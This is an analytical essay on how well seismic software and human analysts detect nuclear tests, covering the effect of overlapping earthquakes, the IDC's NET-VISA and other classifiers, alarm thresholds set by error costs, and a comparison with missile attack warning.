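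A detector can also miss an explosion because an earthquake happens at nearly the same time. In 2025 Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory measured this effect. Their detector found 97 percent of buried explosions of 1.7 tonnes when no earthquake interfered. It found only 37 percent when the signal overlapped with waves from an earthquake within 250 kilometres and 100 seconds of the explosion.

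The explosion and the software were the same in both cases, so the difference in detection rate came entirely from the conditions. If false alarms are rare and the detector reports nothing, an analyst can lower the odds of an explosion by a factor of about 33 when the detection rate is 97 percent, but only by about 1.6 when it is 37 percent.

In the same study, the detection rate for small repeating earthquakes fell from 92 to 16 percent when their waves overlapped with those of other earthquakes. Catalogues may therefore leave out many small events during a swarm, and a detector trained on such a catalogue would learn to treat their waves as noise.

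Accidental overlap should be rare on an ordinary day. Kitov's search found about ten events a day in an area three times that of a circle with a 250-kilometre radius. At that rate, an event would be close enough in time and place to hide an explosion for less than 1 percent of the day, which would lower the average detection rate only from 97 to about 96.5 percent. But after a large earthquake, aftershocks can overlap for hours, and the average would then be a poor measure of the detector's performance.

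Deliberate muffling, or decoupling, makes the explosion's signal smaller, whereas an earthquake adds waves that interfere with it. Software that separates overlapping waves could help with the interference, but it can't recover a signal that never reached the station.

### Why a disputed event can't test a detector

A detector's measured accuracy applies to events of the sizes and conditions it was tested on. The ten Chinese nuclear tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group. Even the smallest moved the ground about 140 times as much as the magnitude 2.75 event of June 2020, so a detector could recognise all ten tests and still do no better than guessing on that event.

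Testing the detector on the 2020 event would not help, because nobody could check whether its result was correct. If it reported an explosion, that could be a correct detection or a false alarm. Suppose a researcher labelled the event an explosion because its P waves were strong. A detector that relied on the same P waves would then match the label whether or not the label was right.

Leaving out disputed events can also make a detector look better than it is, because those events are usually the hard ones. In an invented set of 100 small explosions, 60 gave clear signals and 40 gave faint ones. A detector catches 95 percent of the clear ones and 40 percent of the faint ones, so its true detection rate is 73 percent. If seismologists can establish the cause of only the clear ones, the holdout set will contain no faint ones, and the detector will score 95 percent even though it misses most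 faint explosions.

New information could turn a disputed event into a useful test case, as happened with the Kara Sea earthquake. Records from China's own stations might do the same for the June 2020 event. Until then, researchers testing detectors on events of this size have to rely mainly on small chemical explosions.

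## What human review and time add

Seismologists have few small nuclear tests to learn from, but they have hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions by human analysts. Every day, the analysts in Vienna review the automatic event lists and decide which events really happened. Researchers can use these decisions as labels, real or false, to train and test software. The labels don't show what caused an event, so they can't replace data from nuclear tests. But they let us measure how much people correct a machine, which is important if trust in a detector comes from the process around it.

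### How much the analysts correct

Procopio, Young and Lewis, in *Using Machine Learning to Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness*, counted the corrections analysts made from 1999 to 2009. The software proposed 421,244 events, about 118 a day. Analysts rejected 53 percent of them and added 30,606 real events the software had missed. These additions made up 13 percent of the events the analysts approved.

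Many of the false events had little evidence behind them. The analysts' bulletin left out 91 percent of the events on the first automatic list that only two stations had recorded, and 87 percent of those recorded by three. The software is deliberately sensitive because, as Procopio and colleagues explain, missing an important signal is far worse than reporting a false one. The IDC can use such sensitive software only because people check its output afterwards.

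### A classifier trained on ten years of decisions

Cohen and colleagues used the analysts' decisions to build their classifier, which judges whether a proposed event is real. They took 587,407 events from the first automatic list, covering October 2013 to November 2023. An event counted as real if the analysts' bulletin contained a single match within 5 degrees (about 550 kilometres) and 60 seconds, with signals from at least two of the same stations. By this rule, 41.63 percent were real. They held out the 61,658 events from the last year for testing, which is fairer than a random split.

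For each proposed event, the team estimates the probability π that each station would have recorded a real event of that size and depth in that place. It then adds up how well the stations' actual behaviour fits:

fit = Σ log π (stations that recorded it) + Σ log(1 − π) (stations that did not)

Suppose three stations had chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of recording an event. If the first two recorded it and the last did not, the probability of that pattern is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. If only the last station recorded it, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. An analyst would also distrust the second event, because the two stations most likely to record it did not.

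The real classifier keeps the two sums separate and averages each over the stations. It also checks the waves' arrival times and sizes. A simple formula then combines these measurements with basic facts such as depth, magnitude and the number of stations, so an analyst can see why an event scored badly. The team compared this interpretable model with random forests, which combine many decision trees and are much harder to read. They set each threshold to keep 95 percent of the real events:

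| Classifier | False events rejected |
|---|---|
| Simple formula, basic facts only | 30.2% |
| Simple formula, with arrival times and wave sizes | 34.6% |
| Simple formula, with the pattern of recording and silent stations as well | 59.2% |
| Random forest, station patterns only | 64.2% |
| Random forest, all of these measurements | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement in the simple formula came from the pattern of recording and silent stations. For 1,000 proposed events with the overall share of real ones, the results would be:

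| | Interpretable model | Best random forest |
|---|---|---|
| False events removed, out of 584 | 346 | 419 |
| Real events lost, out of 416 | 21 | 21 |
| Events left for analysts | 633 | 560 |

The interpretable model would cut the analysts' reading by more than a third. But the list has nearly 60,000 events a year, so losing 21 real events per 1,000 would remove about 1,200 a year. The lost events would probably tend to be weak ones that few stations record, because those are the hardest to confirm, and a small secret test would be such an event. Using the scores to decide which events analysts check first would be safer than deleting the low-scoring ones.

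The scores can also help check the analysts' data. The team's companion paper, *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification*, reports that when analysts kept an event with a low score, the score often indicated a problem in the data. In a conference abstract, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues add that the versions of these events in the analysts' bulletin scored much higher.

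### Why the classifier ignores location

Cohen and colleagues deliberately left location out of the final rule, although it helps to predict whether an event is real. Procopio and colleagues found that events in the reviewed bulletin lie almost entirely along the boundaries between tectonic plates, while rejected events can be very far from them. A classifier could therefore become more accurate by rejecting more events in seismically quiet regions. A government that knew this could hold its test in such a region, where the classifier would be more likely to reject it as a false event.

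The team still uses location to work out which stations should have recorded an event, but its final rule does not count an unusual location as evidence against the event. The random forests may do so, because the pattern of stations that recorded an event reveals roughly where it happened. Some of the forests' advantage could come from learning where earthquakes usually happen, though Cohen and colleagues do not test this.

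A rule that gave less weight to detections from seismically quiet regions would score better on a holdout set, because nearly all the real events in the set are earthquakes, which nobody is trying to hide. The rule would also make the detector less useful against a state that tests in secret, and the holdout score would not reveal that weakness.

### NET-VISA and the probability of an event

The IDC's older association program, Global Association, groups signals that could have come from the same event and pays no attention to the stations that recorded nothing. NET-VISA, its planned replacement, asks which set of events would best explain everything the stations reported. It relies on Bayes' rule:

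P(events | signals) ∝ P(signals | events) × P(events)

The first term on the right comes largely from physics. It includes how long waves take to arrive, how they fade with distance, how likely each station is to detect them, and how often noise produces a false signal. The second term describes how often events happen and where. The program starts with a set of possible events and keeps changing it until it can't find a more probable set.

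In an invented example, the odds that an event happened at a certain place and time start at 1 to 10,000. Three stations report signals at the expected moments, and each signal is 100 times as likely if the event was real, so the odds rise to 100 to 1. Then the program accounts for two other stations that each had a 90 percent chance of recording such an event but recorded nothing. Each reduces the odds by a factor of ten, which leaves them even.

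Choosing P(events) raises the same problem as Cohen and colleagues' decision about location. If P(events) were zero wherever no event had been recorded, the program could not detect a test at a new site, however strong the evidence. NET-VISA therefore combines a map of past earthquakes with a small, equal chance of an event anywhere on Earth.

Le Bras, Russell and colleagues (2011), in *Machine Learning at the CTBTO*, evaluated NET-VISA on North Korea's May 2009 nuclear test, using a version trained on data that ended the month before. NET-VISA detected the explosion and linked it to signals at 53 stations, compared with 39 for the older software. The analysts also linked it to 53 stations, then added eight more by hand. The program only had to detect the explosion, not identify it as one.

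The team also compared the two programs over one week in March 2009, treating the analysts' bulletin as correct:

| Magnitude (mb) | Events in the analysts' bulletin | Found by the older software | Found by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 74 | 64.9% | 86.5% |
| 2–3 | 36 | 50.0% | 77.8% |
| 3–4 | 558 | 66.5% | 86.4% |
| Above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 93.3% |

The older software missed about 253 of the 832 events and NET-VISA missed about 105, a reduction of 58 percent. Moore and Russell (2017), in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, give a similar figure, 60 percent. However, NET-VISA did not locate events more precisely that week. Its average error for events between magnitude 3 and 4 was 115 kilometres, compared with 104 for the older software.

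The IDC took a long time to rely on NET-VISA. Le Bras and colleagues thought in 2011 that it could be ready for operational testing within a year. In June 2023, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues were still presenting test results in *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*. They judged those results by having an analyst review the program's events. According to CTBTO, the member states' working group approved NET-VISA's list as the analysts' starting point only in 2025, after six presentations on the plan to its waveform experts.

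The version the group approved uses "long term priors". Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that these are probabilities learned from about five to ten years of data, which should make the results more consistent. They also report that the IDC adds NET-VISA's events to its standard lists.

A detector's measured accuracy can go out of date. Le Bras and colleagues tested software that predicted which automatically detected events analysts would reject. It was right more than 80 percent of the time when its training and test data were close together in time, but its performance fell by 25 to 30 percent when they were years apart, however much training data it had. The team attributed the drop to changes in the station network, because each new station alters which false events the automatic system forms.

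### How reliable the analysts' labels are

Le Bras and colleagues call the analysts' bulletin high in quality but "not exactly the ground truth", especially for small events. To check it, they compared it with catalogues from regional organisations, which have many more nearby stations. The comparison covers the same week in 2009:

| Region | Events in the regional catalogue | Analysts' bulletin: events listed (matched) | NET-VISA: events listed (matched) |
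|---|---|---|---|
| Continental United States | 33 | 4 (4) | 35 (7) |
| Japan | 1,565 | 29 (29) | 52 (33) |
| Europe | 101 | 10 (5) | 43 (11) |
| Central Asia | 101 | 74 (35) | 166 (50) |

NET-VISA matched 101 events in the regional catalogues and the analysts matched 73, so NET-VISA must have found some real events that the analysts missed. In a test that treated the analysts' bulletin as the truth, those events would have counted as errors. But only about a third of NET-VISA's events had a match, compared with 62 percent of the analysts'. Many of the unmatched events are probably false, though some may be real, since a regional catalogue can miss events too.

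The labels also depend on the software that the analysts start from. Le Bras and colleagues expect their comparison to favour the older program, because the analysts built their bulletin from its list. NET-VISA is now due to supply the starting list, so the bias could shift in its favour. NET-VISA also learns from the analysts' bulletin, so if an analyst accepts a false event it proposed, it could become slightly more likely to propose similar ones. To measure the starting list's influence, Le Bras and colleagues suggest giving two equally experienced analysts the same few days of data with different automatic lists, then comparing their bulletins.

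### Using the whole waveform

NET-VISA uses only a summary of each signal, such as its arrival time and size. SIGVISA, a research system by Moore and Russell, uses the full record of ground motion. For each possible event, it predicts how the shaking at a station should begin, peak and fade, then adds the finer wiggles and the background noise. It compares these predictions with the record to search for the events that best explain it.

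Like waveform cross-correlation, SIGVISA uses the fine detail of the waveform to recognise events close to earlier ones. Where it has no earlier events to learn from, it uses the general shape of the shaking and the arrival times. In a trial on the western United States, it found three times as many events as earlier systems, with a quarter of their average location error. Moore and Russell's initial results suggest that it does at least as well as existing systems where there are no earlier events nearby.

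Better detection of small events could affect the treaty. Moore and Russell note that weak monitoring was one factor in the US Senate's decision not to ratify it in 1999. But finding more small events gives analysts more earthquakes and mine blasts to rule out.

### One test among thousands of earthquakes

Cohen and colleagues' data contain about 24,000 real events a year. A program that searched them for nuclear tests and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones would raise about 240 false alarms a year. If it also caught one secret test in a year, only one alarm in 241 would be genuine. The reviewed bulletin lists more events than this dataset, so the true number of false alarms would be higher. Declared tests have happened about once every four years this century, so in most years every alarm would be false.

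In a year with one test, an alarm would have an even chance of being genuine if the program raised about one false alarm per 24,000 harmless events. Seismologists have enough earthquakes to check a rate that low. If a program examined 72,000 harmless events, about three years' worth, without a false alarm, the 95 percent upper bound on its false alarm rate would be one in 24,000.

However, a monitoring organisation could manage with the much worse rate of 1 percent. One seismologist could spend a full day on each of the 240 alarms and finish in about a year. American warning officers in 1979 and 1980 had fewer possible missile threats to assess, about 98 a year, but could not spend a day on any of them.

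### How the cost of an error sets the threshold

A program that estimates the probability of an explosion still needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Koermer, Carmichael and Williams (2025), in *Bayesian Event Categorization Matrix Approach for Explosion Monitoring*, set it by giving each outcome a cost in what statisticians call a loss matrix:

| | Flag as explosion | Do not flag |
|---|---|---|
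| Event is an explosion | 0 | *M* |
| Event is something else | *F* | 0 |

Here *M* is the cost of a missed explosion and *F* is the cost of a false alarm. If the probability of an explosion is *p*, not flagging the event has an expected cost of *pM*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed explosion is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50 percent. It falls to 33 percent if a missed explosion is twice as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

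Koermer and colleagues tried this on 280 events, 155 of them explosions. When they doubled the penalty for a missed explosion, the share of explosions missed fell from 12 to 9 percent, and the false alarm rate rose from 18 to 24 percent. Accuracy stayed at 85 percent, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

The result would look very different in daily monitoring, where explosions don't make up more than half of all events. Wrongly flagging an extra 6 percent of 24,000 earthquakes would add 1,440 false alarms a year. If there were one secret test a year, the lower threshold would catch one more test about every 33 years and add roughly 48,000 false alarms over that time. These error rates come from a difficult dataset with more than half of its measurements missing, so a modern network should do better. An operator would also need to replace the model's starting estimate of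 how common explosions are, which came from their share of the training data, with a realistic one.

The method also checks for events that look unusual for their category. In the team's yes-or-no trials, the program labelled an event "not an explosion" if it looked too unlike the explosions in the training data, even when "explosion" was the choice with the lowest expected loss. This reduces false alarms, but it could dismiss a secret test designed to look unusual. When the program chose among several categories, it instead marked such an event as an outlier that needed further analysis. Marking outliers seems better for a treaty monitor who has time for that analysis.

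The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose there are one nuclear test and 24,000 harmless events a year, and a program flags 90 percent of tests and 1 percent of harmless events. Each alarm then has about a 0.4 percent chance of being a real test. Asking a seismologist to look more closely is worthwhile if missing a test is at least 270 times as bad as wasting a day of the seismologist's time, and most governments would probably agree that it is. Publicly accusing a country on the same evidence would be reckless. If a false accusation were nine times as bad as staying silent about a real test, an accusation would be justified only when the chance of a real test was at least 90 percent.

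Attack warning has a similar range of responses, from checking the equipment to launching missiles. In the earlier example of a warning system, an alarm raised the chance of an attack to 0.09 percent on an ordinary day and 47 percent on a day of crisis. If a mistaken nuclear strike and a failure to answer a real attack were equally bad, the threshold for striking would be a 50 percent chance of attack, and neither alarm would reach it. If a leader thought failing to respond was twice as bad as a mistaken strike, the threshold would be 33 percent, and the crisis alarm from the same detector would pass it.

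### What happens after an alarm

An attack alarm allows only minutes for review, but the evidence about a suspected test can keep improving for weeks. A state can ask the IDC for what the treaty calls expert technical analysis. CTBTO is developing software for this service that compares a new event with earlier ones and estimates the forces at its source. States can also add data from their own seismometers and satellites.

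Air sampling is slower but can reveal fission, as it did after two of North Korea's tests. The CTBTO had certified 26 of its 40 planned xenon systems by the end of 2025. It also studies the xenon already in the air, because the amount varies widely and could hide the trace of a test or be mistaken for one.

If the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force, diplomacy would follow the technical work. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) explains that the treaty's Executive Council would review the findings of an on-site inspection and decide whether to act. The members could suspend a state's rights under the treaty or refer the case to the United Nations. Each step would give the accused state a chance to respond and other states a chance to find a mistake.

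Analysts can correct a badly formed event within days, but they can't recover measurements that were never made. Beyond that, extra time helps only if it brings new evidence, which outsiders still lack for the disputed 2020 event near Lop Nor.

A government that misses one nuclear test may also be able to detect a later one, because a state developing a new weapon may need several. If each test had an independent 61 percent chance of detection, three in a row would go undetected only 6 percent of the time. The tests might not be independent, since a method that hid one could hide the next. A government that misses a nuclear attack may have no later chance to correct the mistake.

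### Whether equal ground truth would justify equal trust

Suppose attack warning had the same kind of evidence as test monitoring, or better, and a detector had correctly identified all 59 of 59 real attacks. The lower bound on its detection rate would then be 95 percent. Someone who thinks only real events matter should trust it as much as a seismic detector with the same record.

Equal error rates don't seem to be enough reason to trust the two detectors equally, because they have different jobs. The seismic detector flags events for people to study, and its false alarms mostly waste their time. An alarm from the attack detector may leave a leader only minutes to choose between retaliating and waiting. Equal error rates could justify equal confidence in what the detectors report, but not equal willingness to act on it. The view that trust comes from the surrounding process is right on this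 point.

Attack warning leaves reviewers little time to catch mistakes, so the detector must make fewer to begin with. This makes it more necessary to validate the detector against ground truth in advance.

A rough calculation shows how much more. Suppose a government wants the chance of a mistaken nuclear response to stay below 1 percent per century, or about 0.0001 a year. If reviewers catch a share *c* of serious false alarms, the system can raise at most 0.0001/(1 − *c*) of them a year. The formula for quiet years then gives the length of record needed to confirm that rate with 95 percent confidence:

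| Share of false alarms that reviewers catch | Highest acceptable rate per year | Years without a false alarm needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 30 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 300 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 55% | 0.0002 | 13,500 |

The last row is there because officers recognised all five of the best-known serious false alarms between 1979 and 1995. If those were independent trials, five successes out of five would show only that reviewers catch at least 55 percent of false alarms. The true rate is probably much higher, since American officers also correctly dismissed 147 possible threats in 18 months. But most of those were easier cases, and none of them arose during a nuclear crisis.

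Reviewers could also score well by dismissing nearly everything, including a real attack. Seismic analysts have the same incentive to dismiss events, but researchers can compare the analysts' bulletin with regional catalogues and count the events the analysts missed, which nobody can do for warning officers.

No warning system will run for 3,000 years without a false alarm, so a government can't wait for such a record. It can give reviewers more time, for example by ordering a delayed strike that it can cancel, as Falcone and colleagues propose. If the extra time let reviewers catch 99.9 percent of false alarms instead of 90 percent, the record needed would fall from 3,000 years to 30.
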